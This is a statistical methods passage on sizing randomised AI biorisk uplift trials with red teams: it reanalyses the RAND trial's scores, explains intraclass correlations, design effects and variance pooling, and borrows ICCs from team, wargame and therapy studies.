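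The smallest uplift that would change a decision is a better target for planners than the 0.22-point difference in this trial, which was a decrease. In the Amazon trial, Gupta and colleagues counted an increase as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the metric's range. RAND's scale runs from 1 to 9, so 10% of its range is 0.8 points. The RAND trial had about 35% power to detect a true uplift of that size. About 33 teams, 11 with only the internet and 22 with AI, would have raised the power to 80%.

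These numbers depend on standard deviations that twelve teams are too few to estimate precisely. If both arms have the same true standard deviation, the best estimate from the scores is 0.89 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 1.56. At the upper end, a new trial would need about three times as many teams as the estimate of 0.89 suggests. The difference between the two arms' standard deviations, 0.58 and 1.00, could easily be due to chance, so it would be risky to plan a trial on the assumption that internet-only teams vary less.

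### Accounting for scenarios

Part of the variation between teams came from the scenarios. The three teams in scenario 2 averaged 4.22, while those in scenario 1 averaged 2.69. The graders likewise considered scenario 2 the easiest biologically, because its goals were modest, and scenario 1 the hardest, because they treated anything short of full success as failure.

An analyst can remove this variation by blocking on scenario, which means comparing teams only with others that worked on the same one. With the internet-only, LLM A and LLM B teams as three separate arms, blocking reduces the unexplained variance by about a third, from 0.78 to 0.51. With the two LLM arms combined, it falls from 0.79 to 0.57.

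If the remaining variance were known exactly, reducing it from 0.78 to 0.51 would narrow the confidence interval by 19%. But the analyst has to estimate it. Blocking also requires estimating four scenario averages, which reduces the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating the variance) from nine to six. This raises the cut-off for significance from 2.26 to 2.45 standard errors, so the interval for the overall difference between AI and internet-only teams narrows from ±1.22 points to ±1.07, or by about 12%.

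The interval from the published test is slightly narrower still, at ±1.03, even though that test ignores scenarios. It uses the internet-only arm's own low standard deviation, while the blocked analysis assumes the same variance for all arms. With only four internet-only teams, it is unclear which approach is more accurate. In a larger trial, losing three degrees of freedom to blocking would hardly matter, and blocking would be an easy choice if scenarios differ in difficulty. The RAND scores suggest that they do, but the differences between scenarios are not statistically significant.

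Blocking does not help the results generalise to other scenarios. The AI teams scored below the internet-only team in three scenarios, by averages of 0.78, 0.15 and 0.76 points, and above it in scenario 4, by 0.81. If the effect of AI varies with the scenario, the trial has four observations of it, one per scenario. Treating them as a sample of possible scenarios gives an interval of about −1.4 to +1.0 points. The trial cannot establish whether AI was truly more useful in scenario 4, since the result there depends heavily on the one team that disputed the premise.

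### What the null result excludes

The experiment is good evidence against a very large average uplift from these two models. Internet-only teams averaged 3.5, so AI would have had to add 3.5 points to bring the average plan to the satisfactory range. That is far above the upper end of the confidence interval. The data are just about compatible with an uplift of 0.8 points, which would bring the average plan to about 4.3, and with a loss of more than a point.

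The experiment is much weaker evidence that the models had no effect. Mouton and colleagues conclude that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of models available in summer 2023. The scores alone do not establish this, because a trial this small would usually have missed a moderate improvement. They also cite the chat logs, in which they found no AI output that gave teams a meaningful advantage over the internet, and the fact that no team with AI produced a satisfactory plan. But the internet-only teams produced none either, which suggests that the task was hard for researchers with 80 hours each and leaves open whether AI made it somewhat easier.

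An average can also hide rare successes, which may matter more than the average when one workable plan could cause a catastrophe. None of the eight AI teams in the main comparison produced a satisfactory plan. Even if 30% of such teams could produce one, the chance that none of eight would do so is 6%. Satisfactory plans are therefore probably not common among AI teams, but the trial cannot show that they are rare.

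The experiment was also limited in scope. It covered planning but not laboratory work. Both models had safeguards, and Mouton and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models. They acknowledge that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Some later trials of individuals using newer models, including *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), did find uplift.

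### Other experiments with teams

Meta's exercise with pairs, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, is the closest published comparison. Pairs in the AI group could use Llama 3 with web search, code execution and a search tool for hundreds of scientific papers. Experts scored the plans and discussed their scores in a process similar to RAND's. Meta found no significant uplift overall, or when it analysed the two model sizes and the chemical and biological scenarios separately.

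Meta's published account omits details needed to judge that result. It says each team was "assigned" to a condition, but not whether this was random. It mentions a preliminary study and a power analysis showing that the sample was large enough, but does not give the smallest effect the trial could detect. It also leaves out the number of teams and the spread of their scores, so nobody outside Meta can calculate a confidence interval like the one for RAND. Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing biological or chemical attacks, but the null result could reflect either a precise estimate near zero or a trial too small to detect anything but a large effect.

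No public red-team uplift experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomised teams of several people. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier uplift studies with human participants and describe random assignment of teams only in RAND's. Developers' recent trials mostly compare small numbers of individuals. For example, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, Anthropic reports a virology trial with six people in the internet-only arm and twelve in the arm that used the new model.

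Such reports can make it hard to tell people from teams. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic trial with "groups of 8-10 participants", but these groups were the trial's arms, not teams working together. Counts of people can also differ between reports. Gupta and colleagues give 527 participants for the Amazon trial, but *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) gives nearly 800 for what looks like the same study and does not explain the difference.

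Summaries of the RAND experiment also use different sample sizes. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* lists 45, the number of people, while Gupta and colleagues list 15, the number of teams including the three extra ones. Both are correct counts of who took part, but the p-value of 0.64 comes from comparing eight teams with four.

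## Estimating the correlation from earlier exercises

Planners must choose the number of teams before they know how similar teammates' scores will be or how much joint plans will vary. They can estimate both from earlier exercises, even ones without a control group, if the organisers kept suitable records.

### What an exercise must have recorded

Estimating an ICC requires a separate score for each team member, so an exercise like RAND's, which graded only joint plans, can't provide an estimate. Organisers who want joint plans can also give members a short individual test at the end, although the ICC from that test will not apply to the plans.

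Each score also needs a team label, an arm and a scenario. Without team labels, the analyst can't tell which participants worked together. Without the arm and the scenario, the analyst can't separate the effect of AI and the difficulty of the task from differences between teams. It also helps to know who graded each piece of work, and whether the organisers formed the teams at random or recruited existing groups.

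### The analysis-of-variance estimator

Suppose an earlier exercise had four teams of three, and each member received a score from 0 to 100:

| Team | Member scores | Team average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46, 66, 86 | 66 |
| 2 | 27, 49, 50 | 42 |
| 3 | 44, 55, 63 | 54 |
| 4 | 18, 48, 48 | 38 |

The first step is to estimate W, the variance within teams. The squared distances between each member's score and their team's average add up to 1,920. Twelve scores minus four estimated averages leave eight degrees of freedom, so W is 1,920/8, or 240.

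The second step is to estimate B, the variance between teams. The four team averages have a variance of 160, but B is smaller than that, because averages of three people would differ somewhat even if all teams were equally good. Personal deviations alone contribute W/3, or 80, to the variance of the averages. Subtracting this leaves a B of 80. The ICC is therefore

80 / (80 + 240) = 0.25

The design effect is 1.5, and the twelve people are worth eight independent ones.

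Statistical software usually presents the same calculation as a table of mean squares. The mean square within teams (MSW) is W. The mean square between teams (MSB) is the variance of the team averages multiplied by the team size, here 480. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* gives the formula B = (MSB − MSW)/m, where m is the average team size.

Four teams are far too few for a useful estimate. The 95% confidence interval for this ICC, calculated from the ratio of the two mean squares, runs from about −0.27 to 0.90.

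### Estimating within arms and scenarios

Now suppose teams 1 and 3 had AI and the other two had only the internet. The AI teams average 60 points and the others 40. The first calculation included this gap in the variation between teams. But a trial compares the arms, so its standard error depends only on how much teams vary within an arm.

The team averages have a variance of only 40 around their own arm's average, less than the 80 that personal deviations alone would produce. B therefore comes out at −40 and the ICC at −0.2. The same twelve scores give an ICC of 0.25 if the analyst ignores the arms.

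Scenarios need similar treatment. Singh, Liddy and colleagues (2015), in *Intracluster correlation coefficients for sample size calculations related to cardiovascular disease prevention*, estimated ICCs for medical practices in nine regions and treated the regions as fixed strata, so that differences between regions did not count as differences between practices. An uplift analyst can do the same with scenarios if several teams worked on each. If every team had its own scenario, the analyst cannot tell whether a team did well because it was strong or because its task was easy. The estimate should also match the planned analysis, using the variance within scenarios if the trial will compare teams within scenarios, or the larger variance that includes differences between scenarios if the trial will ignore them.

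A mixed model does all of this in one step. It is a regression with ordinary terms for arm, scenario and grader, plus a random deviation for each team whose variance is B. Unlike the hand calculation, it easily handles absent members and uneven numbers of teams per scenario, and it can estimate separate variances for each arm.

Its settings matter when there are few teams. Wang, Yandell and Rutledge (1992), in *The dilemma of negative analysis of variance estimators of intraclass correlation*, compared five estimators. With equal group sizes, restricted maximum likelihood gives the same estimate as the analysis of variance, as long as that estimate is positive. Plain maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the ICC because it does not allow for the degrees of freedom used to estimate averages. For the four teams above, before splitting them into arms, it would give 0.14 instead of 0.25.

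Access to AI may change how alike teammates are, so analysts should estimate the ICC separately in each arm. But a typical exercise cannot show whether the arms differ. With six teams of three per arm and a true ICC of 0.2 in both, the standard error is about 0.28 for each arm's estimate and about 0.40 for the difference between them, so even a gap of 0.5 could easily be chance. Unless several exercises show the same gap, a pooled within-arm estimate is safer for planning.

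### How precise an ICC estimate is

Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Determining the Sample Size for a Cluster-Randomised Trial Using Knowledge Elicitation*, use a large-sample formula from Swiger and colleagues for the variance of an estimated ICC. For k teams of m people, with N people in total, it is

2(N − 1)(1 − ρ)²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]² / [m²(N − k)(k − 1)]

The standard error is the square root of this. With twelve teams of three and a true ICC of 0.2, the standard error is 0.19, almost as large as the ICC. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 170 teams, or roughly 500 people. That is more than four times the median sample size of the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners.

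Suppose twelve teams of three in a single arm gave a correlation estimate of 0.2. The 95% interval would run from about −0.12 to 0.60, so the effective sample size in a new trial with thirty-six people could be anywhere from about 47 down to 16.

Extra teams usually improve the estimate more than extra members do. *Sample sizes for cluster-randomised trials with continuous outcomes* (Lewis and Julious, 2021) compares two pilot trials with 160 participants each and an estimated ICC of 0.05. By the most cautious of its three methods, the upper end of the 95% interval is 0.275 with eight clusters of 20 and 0.514 with four clusters of 40.

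Medical researchers often run a small pilot trial to obtain an ICC for the main one. Eldridge, Costelloe and colleagues (2016), in *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?*, simulated this practice and concluded that pilots are usually too small for the purpose. Main trials planned from them also tend to be too small, and their sizes vary widely. In a conference abstract, *Is a pilot study useful to determine the size of a cluster randomised trial?*, Kerry, Eldridge and colleagues considered a main trial that needs 34 clusters. Half of their simulated five-cluster pilots gave an estimate of 27 clusters or fewer, a tenth gave 10 or fewer, and another tenth gave 59 or more.

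Practice has hardly changed in response. Simpson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial*, reviewed 170 pilots published from 2010 to 2020 and found a median of four clusters per arm, whether or not the researchers reported an ICC. A red-team exercise with twelve teams therefore has more clusters than a typical medical pilot, but still far too few to estimate the ICC precisely.

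### Negative estimates should stay negative

Small exercises often produce negative ICC estimates by chance. With twelve teams of three, this happens about one time in six when the true ICC is 0.2, and slightly more than half the time when it is zero. Analysts commonly replace negative estimates with zero or leave them out of the report. Some software replaces them automatically, as SAS's *Negative Variance Component Estimates* explains. A published ICC of zero may therefore have originally been estimated as −0.2.

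Setting a negative ICC estimate to zero does little harm in a single exercise, and Wang and colleagues found that it even reduces the average squared error. But it biases the average of many estimates, because chance overestimates remain while chance underestimates are removed or reduced. Suppose the true ICC is zero in a long series of exercises with twelve teams of three. The average estimate is close to zero if negative estimates are kept, about 0.07 if they are set to zero, and about 0.14 if they go unreported. More exercises would not correct this bias. For small ICCs, Wang and colleagues found biases of 15% to 1,000% of the true value under these practices, against usually less than 10% for the unaltered analysis-of-variance estimate.

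An analyst should therefore record the negative ICC estimate with its standard error. A planner can still decline to use a negative ICC when choosing the number of teams, since that choice comes after the estimates are combined.

### Carrying forward the spread of joint plans

Planners of trials that grade one plan per team need the between-team standard deviation. The RAND scores are the only published source for estimating it for red-team plans. They give an estimate of 0.88 points (95% interval about 0.61 to 1.61) when the two LLM arms are kept separate, and almost the same estimate when those arms are combined.

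The required number of teams grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it is seven times as large at the upper end of this interval as at the lower end. A new trial with equal arms and 80% power to detect a difference of 0.8 points needs about 40 teams if the standard deviation is 0.88, about 20 if it is 0.61, and about 130 if it is 1.61. More than 60 teams would have to complete an earlier exercise to narrow the range of required team numbers to a factor of two.

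The standard deviation also includes graders' errors, so it should be larger in a new trial with fewer graders per criterion than RAND's four. If the earlier organisers kept each grader's ratings, the analyst can estimate the graders' errors and adjust for the new number of graders.

### Pooling exercises and building a prior

Combining several exercises gives a more precise estimate. If five exercises, each with twelve teams of three, had the same true ICC of 0.2, their average would have a standard error of about 0.09, compared with 0.19 for a single exercise. Weighting each exercise by its number of teams is safer than weighting it by its estimated precision. Swiger's formula calculates the standard error from the estimated ICC, and for teams of three the result is smaller for very low and very high estimates than for moderate ones, so weighting by precision would give extreme estimates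 too much weight.

Exercises with different tasks and participants, however, will probably have different ICCs, so even a precise average of them may poorly predict the ICC in the next trial. The planner needs a distribution of plausible values, which Bayesian statisticians call a prior. Turner, Thompson and Spiegelhalter build one from many earlier ICCs in *Prior distributions for the intracluster correlation coefficient, based on multiple previous estimates*, allowing for differences in the relevance and precision of those ICCs.

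Tishkovskaya and colleagues adapted the method for a trial of treatment for incontinence after a stroke. The ICC estimate from their feasibility trial, which had 12 clusters and 413 participants, was too imprecise to use alone, so they collected 34 ICC estimates from 16 trials. Their model treats each published estimate as a noisy measurement of a true ICC. The true ICCs for different outcomes in one trial vary around that trial's average, and the trials' averages vary around an overall average. Experts rated how relevant each trial and each outcome was to the planned study. A low rating lets an estimate differ more from the overall average, which reduces its influence.

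The resulting distribution has a median of 0.03 and a 95% range from 0.001 to 0.33. Even with 34 estimates, the ICC remains uncertain, but values near the bottom of the range are far more likely than values near the top. Tishkovskaya and colleagues used the median to plan their sample size and arrived at 450 to 480 participants, compared with 500 to 600 from a conventional calculation.

This approach would be hard to apply to red-team exercises for two reasons. First, the model allows only ICCs between 0 and 1, so it excludes cases where teammates' scores are less alike than those of people on different teams. Second, no public red-team uplift experiment appears to have reported an ICC for teammates, so a prior would have to rest on team studies from other fields, most of which would get low relevance ratings.

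### Planning with an uncertain value

Using only the median ICC ignores the rest of the prior distribution. Williamson, Tishkovskaya and Wilson (2025), in *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance*, average the power over the whole distribution instead. They draw an ICC from the prior, calculate the trial's power as if that value were true, repeat this 10,000 times and take the mean, which they call assurance. For the stroke trial with 40 clusters, 80% power at the median ICC requires 480 participants, but 80% assurance requires 680. With 50 clusters, the requirements fall to 450 and 550, so spreading participants over more clusters also makes the plan less sensitive to a wrong ICC.

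Trials with small teams are much less sensitive still to the ICC, because the design effect cannot exceed the team size. Suppose a trial scores members individually, with a standard deviation of 20, and aims to detect a 10-point effect. At an ICC of 0.2, it needs about 60 teams of three for 80% power. With the same teams, power is 91% if the ICC is zero and 65% if it is 0.5. The equally weighted average across the three ICC values is 79%, and using 64 teams raises that average to 80%.

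The standard deviation of joint-plan scores has no such upper limit. A 40-team trial, sized using RAND's standard deviation of 0.88, has 80% power to detect an effect of 0.8 points if that value is right, but its power is only about 33% if the true value is 1.61. Averaged over the standard deviations consistent with the twelve RAND scores, its power is about 74%. Raising that average to 80% requires roughly 50 teams.

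Lewis and Julious average the required sample size over the uncertainty in the ICC. In their main example, ignoring the uncertainty gives 50 clusters, and averaging gives 58, 70 or 100, depending on how they calculate the interval for the ICC. The method is simple, but it protects the trial's power less than it seems to. The required size is a linear function of the ICC, so averaging it gives the same result as using the average ICC. In the version that gives 58 clusters, the ICC's uncertainty is symmetrical, and the whole increase comes from replacing negative values with zero. Assurance more directly addresses the planner's problem, the chance of missing a real effect.

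#### Re-estimating the variance midway

Researchers can also start with a provisional number of teams, estimate the variance from the first results and then adjust the total. Unlike data from earlier exercises, these results come from the experiment's own task, participants and graders. To keep the results from influencing the decision, the organisers should fix the adjustment rule in advance, and the person who applies it should preferably not know which teams had AI. Estimating the variance without the arm labels means that any effect of AI inflates it, but only moderately. With arms of equal size and a standard deviation of 0.88, a true effect of 0.8 points adds about 20%.

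Lewis and Julious note that this approach is not always feasible. A trial like RAND's, with seven weeks of work followed by expert grading, would take months to produce its first variance estimate, and developers might update or withdraw the AI model in the meantime. The estimate would also not be very precise. After 20 teams in two arms, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the variance is nearly four times the lower limit.

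#### Planning for the worst case

The most cautious option is to plan for the least favourable correlation that seems plausible. In medical trials with large clusters, this can make the trial impractically large. In an example from Lewis and Julious, using the upper end of the 95% interval raises the number of clusters from 50 to between 150 and 400.

For member scores in teams of three, planning for a higher ICC requires a much smaller increase in sample size. The trial that needs 60 teams at an ICC of 0.2 needs about 86 at 0.5, and about 130 even if teammates' scores are identical. Planning for 0.5 looks like a reasonable precaution when the only evidence is one small exercise.

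For joint plans, designing for the top of RAND's interval would take 130 teams instead of 40. A possible compromise is to use a one-sided 80% upper limit, which gives a standard deviation of 1.14 points and requires about 67 teams. The choice depends on how bad it would be to miss a real effect, and on whether the organisers could run a second trial if the first proved too small.

### When an old estimate does not transfer

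Even a precise estimate of the ICC can be wrong for a new trial. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* describes ICCs as highly context dependent, and much of the context can change from one red-team exercise to the next.

A new task can change the variance both between teams and among members of the same team. If a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, scores bunch at the bottom of the scale and neither teams nor members differ much. On an easier task, the same people's scores might spread out. Reusing a standard deviation in points is unsafe when the scale or the panel of graders changes, although dividing by the length of the scale gives a rough conversion. RAND's 0.88 points are 11% of the range from 1 to 9, or 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

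A different group of participants can change the ICC even if teamwork has the same influence as before. In the earlier example, B is 80 and W is 320, so the ICC is 0.2. If the new trial recruits people with more similar skills, W might fall to 160. The ICC then rises to 0.33, but the trial becomes more precise because the variance of a three-person team's average falls from 187 to 133. Planners should therefore carry forward both B and W, not just the ICC.

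Team size affects the ICC as well as entering the design effect formula directly. In a pair, both people probably work on everything, while a team of six may split into subgroups or follow one leader. The minimum possible ICC is also higher for larger teams, so an estimate of −0.4 from teams of three cannot apply to teams of five. Working time may matter too, since teammates have far more opportunity to influence one another in seven weeks than in six hours.

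Stronger AI is the hardest change to allow for. If a model does most of the planning, teams may hand in similar plans, and team scores in the AI arm may vary less. If only some teams know how to use the model well, scores may vary more. RAND's scores, from 2023 models, are little help in predicting which would happen now. Users change too, and one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that repeating a study with the same people six months later would give different results because they would be more familiar with the models. Estimates from an internet-only arm should stay useful for longer, but even they are less useful once search engines include AI answers.

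### Reporting variances without revealing plans

Pooling depends on what earlier researchers publish. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers who run clustered trials to report their ICCs, along with the averages, standard deviations and group sizes needed to combine results, and to share anonymised data on individual participants. Simpson and colleagues argue that an ICC from a small pilot is worth reporting because others can pool it, even though it is a poor basis on its own for planning the next trial.

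Much of the relevant data is private. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. Published studies often omit details of their methods, and one practitioner complained that it can be impossible to tell from developers' reports whether participants had a day or a week.

Security is a good reason to withhold attack plans and chat logs, but a much weaker reason to withhold variances. For each arm, a developer could publish the number of teams, the team size, and either B and W or, if teams submitted joint plans, the between-team standard deviation. An attacker would learn nothing from those numbers about how to carry out the task. A developer or government body with several unpublished exercises could also pool the results internally and release only the combined estimates.

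## Correlations found in comparable team studies

Planners have no published ICC from a red-team exercise, so they have to borrow a value from another field. The ideal source would be an experiment in which small, randomly formed teams work together on a hard task and each member is then scored separately. The closest available studies either use suitable teams but score only their joint work, or score individual patients or students who have no joint task.

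### Pairs and teams working with AI

The most useful experiment of this kind is in Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025). They recruited 2,234 people online to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person worked with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and had 40 minutes to submit as many ads as possible. The 1,258 human-AI teams had only one person each, so only the 493 human pairs can be used to measure how alike teammates are. The platform paired people as they became available, which is close to random.

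The published standard errors are enough to calculate an ICC for the number of ads that each member submitted. They imply a standard deviation of about 6.15 ads for pairs and 4.03 for individual members, or variances of 37.8 and 16.2. If partners' counts were unrelated, the variance of a pair's total would be twice that of one member's count, or 32.5. The actual variance is 16% larger, and with pairs this excess equals the ICC:

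37.8/32.5 − 1 ≈ 0.16

The 95% interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.25. It is approximate because the formula assumes normally distributed scores, and counts of ads are skewed.

This ICC is hard to interpret because each ad counted towards the total of the partner who submitted it, even though it was joint work and both partners had to confirm the submission. If either partner had been equally likely to submit each ad, the same pair totals would have produced an ICC of about 0.66. The actual ICC was much lower, which suggests that one partner often did most of the submitting. Pairs differed considerably in output, but this uneven split made partners' individual counts less alike. A test that each partner took alone might have given a quite different ICC.

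*Too Late to Prune* (2026) has a design closer to that of a red-team trial. The researchers randomly formed 150 teams of three students at a Chinese university, divided among five conditions, and had them work with generative AI. Teammates sat at partitioned workstations and could communicate only by chat, which made it difficult for teams to influence one another. The outcome was a score for the whole team, so the researchers expressed the smallest detectable effect in between-team standard deviations. With 30 teams per condition, it was 0.74. On RAND's scale, where the between-team standard deviation was about 0.88 points, that would be 0.65 points.

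Two other experiments collected data that could yield a more relevant ICC. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a pilot trial in which student teams worked through 18 emergency scenarios with or without a language model. The researchers compared team averages but also tested how much each student remembered. An ICC for those test scores would be more useful to red-team planners than one for the number of ads. In *Out of sync* (2026), 17 student teams spent five weeks with an AI teammate whose persona varied by team. The analysis used mixed models, some of which could provide an ICC.

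### Wargames and cybersecurity competitions

Wargames resemble red-team exercises in that a small group takes on a role, discusses a fictional crisis and agrees on a plan. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a three-hour game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six randomly assigned players acted as the cabinet of a country in conflict with a nuclear-armed neighbour. Some teams had a cyber weapon against the neighbour's nuclear command system, some had a weakness in their own, and others had both or neither.

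Each team wrote one response plan per scenario, so the main outcomes are team scores and cannot be used to estimate an ICC. Many of them are yes-or-no choices, for which the between-team standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of teams making the choice. In the first scenario, 33% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert, which gives a standard deviation of 0.47. In the second, 9% used nuclear weapons, which gives 0.29.

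The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 0.5, so a red-team trial that only records whether each plan is workable could be designed without data from earlier exercises. But such outcomes carry little information. With 20 teams per arm, if 10% of internet-only teams produced a workable plan, about half of the teams in the AI arm would have to produce one for the trial to have 80% power.

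In the first scenario of the same game, about 40% of teams with the cyber weapon went on nuclear alert, compared with 28% of the others. Schneider and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the weapon. If half of the 115 teams had the weapon, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Counting the 580 players instead of the teams would reduce the standard error to about 4 points and make the same gap look highly significant.

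Players also filled in individual surveys after each scenario, and Schneider and colleagues have published replication files, so it may be possible to calculate an ICC from the answers. That ICC would probably overstate how similar teammates' skills are, because many questions asked players to explain decisions their team had made together.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team chose actions in two successive moves. Of the teams that acted aggressively in the first move, 94% did so again in the second (95% interval 86% to 100%), compared with 65% (50% to 78%) of the teams that had first tried to calm the situation. Neither treatment in the first move had a detectable effect on the teams, so the difference probably reflects their lasting tendencies. This supports treating a team's deviation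 as persisting through an exercise. It also means that two tasks completed by the same team provide less information than two completed by different teams.

An ICC calculated from teams simulated with language models would be hard to trust, even though simulating thousands of teams would be cheap. Lamparth and colleagues had three models from 2023 and 2024 play the same game. The simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. In human teams, differences between members are a major reason some teams do better than others. Newer models may simulate people better, but planners would have to check them against real teams before relying on them.

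Cybersecurity competitions are another possible source, since teams work under time pressure on difficult technical problems. A platform that records which member solved each problem could provide an ICC, but a leaderboard of team totals can't. Dividing up the problems would make teammates' scores less alike, much as uneven submitting did in the advertising experiment. Competitors also often choose their own teammates, so their teams may differ from one another more than randomly formed teams would.

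### Work groups and group treatment

Many published ICCs come from management research, where employees rate things such as leadership or cohesion and researchers average the answers within each work group. Bliese and colleagues, in a guide to mixed models for organisational researchers, note that members of a group often answer more alike than chance would predict. According to *Justifying Aggregation with Consensus-Based Constructs* (2015), researchers typically report both an ICC(1) and an ICC(2). Planners who take values from this literature need ICC(1) for the design effect formula. ICC(2) is the reliability of the group's average, and it is higher than ICC(1) whenever members' answers are positively correlated. In a team of six with an ICC(1) of 0.1, the ICC(2) is 0.4, and using it in the formula by mistake would double the design effect from 1.5 to 3.

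Established teams can have low ICCs. *A cluster-randomized controlled study to evaluate a team coaching concept* reports eight measures of teamwork for the staff of rehabilitation clinics, with ICCs from 0.038 to 0.075 before the coaching and from −0.017 to 0.038 six months after it. The clusters were whole clinics whose staff had already worked together, yet colleagues' opinions of their teamwork differed almost as much as those of people from different clinics.

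The highest ICCs come from an experiment with businesses. *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments* (2026) reanalyses a trial in which Colombian car parts manufacturers received consulting to improve their management, 53 of them in groups of two to eight. The ICCs for separate measures of management ranged from 0.185 to 0.457. The ICC for the overall score was above 0.5, possibly because some of the noise in each measure averages out. These values are imprecise; if the groups averaged about five firms, an ICC of 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.15. The group members were also firms rather than people, and firms in the same group may have been similar before the consulting began.

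There is far more evidence on group therapy. *Does the Group in Group Psychotherapy Matter?* (Kivlighan, Aloe and colleagues, 2020) combined 169 estimates from 37 studies and found an average ICC of 0.06 for members' outcomes after treatment. Individual trials give similar results. *Effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and implementation of WHO psychological interventions for migrant populations*, the plan for a trial in Italy, reports ICCs of 0.06 to 0.14 from RE-DEFINE, an earlier trial of the same group programme. In *Cognitive behavioral treatment for depressed adolescents*, the ICCs ranged from 0.012 to 0.099, with an average of 6.5 people per cluster.

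Therapy groups are about the same size as red teams, but no joint plan links their members' outcomes. Members discuss their problems together, but each tries to improve their own health. They also often share a leader, as the US National Institutes of Health notes in its guidance on such trials. A skilled therapist can help everyone in a group, whereas organisers of an uplift trial usually try to keep facilitators from affecting the results. The lack of a joint task probably makes the correlations from therapy groups too low for red teams, while the shared leader makes them somewhat too high.

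Some researchers have ignored clustering because their ICCs were low. The study of depressed adolescents did so because its design effects were no higher than 1.55, below the common threshold of 2 for making a correction. But a design effect of 1.55 makes an uncorrected standard error about 20% too small and raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 12%. *The Effect of “In Favor of Myself”*, a study of a body image programme for adolescents, also ignored clustering because the ICCs were only 0.03 to 0.07. With about 23 participants in each of nine groups, the design effects would have been roughly 1.7 to 2.6. *Effects of AI-mediated real-time feedback on motivation and motor skill learning* calls class-level ICCs of up to 0.03 negligible, but in a class of 30, an ICC of 0.03 gives a design effect of nearly 1.9.

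### Converting the values to small teams

These ICCs correspond to the following design effects for teams of three and six:

| Study | Groups | Outcome | ICC | Design effect, teams of three | Design effect, teams of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and Aral | 493 pairs | Ads submitted | 0.16 (95% interval about 0.08 to 0.25) | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| Colombian firms | 53 firms in groups of 2 to 8 | Management practices | 0.185 to 0.457; overall above 0.5 | 1.37 to 1.91; overall above 2 | 1.93 to 3.29; overall above 3.5 |
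| Kivlighan and colleagues | Therapy groups in 37 studies | Outcomes after treatment | 0.06 on average | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| RE-DEFINE | Groups in a psychological programme | Distress, wellbeing, disability | 0.06 to 0.14 | 1.12 to 1.28 | 1.30 to 1.70 |
| Depressed adolescents | Clusters averaging 6.5 people | Depression and related outcomes | 0.012 to 0.099 | 1.02 to 1.20 | 1.06 to 1.50 |
| Rehabilitation staff, before coaching | Existing clinics | Opinions of teamwork | 0.038 to 0.075 | 1.08 to 1.15 | 1.19 to 1.38 |
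| Rehabilitation staff, after coaching | Existing clinics | Opinions of teamwork | −0.017 to 0.038 | 0.97 to 1.08 | 0.92 to 1.19 |
| Body image programme | 9 groups of about 23 | Self-esteem, body image and similar | 0.03 to 0.07 | 1.06 to 1.14 | 1.15 to 1.35 |
| AI feedback in sports classes | Whole classes | Motivation and motor skills | Up to 0.03 | Up to 1.06 | Up to 1.15 |

Except for the interval for the advertising pairs, the ranges show the lowest and highest ICCs among a study's outcomes. They are not confidence intervals, and the uncertainty in each ICC may be larger than the range suggests. The conversion also assumes that the ICC would stay the same in a team of a different size, which is a large assumption for clinics and classes, where people may hardly interact with most of the other members.

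### What seems to affect the correlation

ICCs seem to depend on the kind of outcome. Those for feelings, symptoms and opinions are mostly below 0.1 and never above 0.14, while the two highest rows concern work or business practices. This may be because people keep their own moods and opinions even after spending time in a group, whereas a good or bad method spreads quickly among people who work together. But the pattern rests largely on two studies, one with an unusual way of crediting work and the other with firms as members. The sports classes do not fit the pattern, since their ICCs were very low for motor skills as well as for motivation, although students who learn side by side don't necessarily work as a team.

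Kivlighan and colleagues found that ICCs in group therapy were highest when an observer rated the outcome. Red-team trials usually rely on expert ratings, which is a reason to plan for an ICC above the therapy average. The observers' own leniency or strictness could explain some of the difference.

There is little evidence that longer contact raises the ICC. Kivlighan and colleagues found no significant effect of treatment length, and the pairs who made ads for 40 minutes had a higher ICC than the clinic staff. What people do together may matter more than how long they spend together. A red team that works for seven weeks could therefore have a high or low ICC, depending on whether its members solve problems jointly or work on separate parts. Group size had no significant effect in the therapy studies either, but this is weak evidence about how teams of three and six differ when each has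 to produce a plan.

The advertising experiment also provides some evidence that AI can make people's texts more similar while their productivity still varies greatly. On a measure of similarity in meaning, ads from people working with the AI agent were about 30% closer to their condition's average text than ads from human pairs. People working with the agent produced an average of 5.8 ads each, with a standard deviation of about 5.3, compared with an average of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 4.0 in human pairs. Red teams that use the same model might likewise submit similar plans but differ widely in how well they carry them out. It would therefore be unsafe to assume a smaller spread of scores in the AI arm just because the plans are likely to be similar.

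### A planning range

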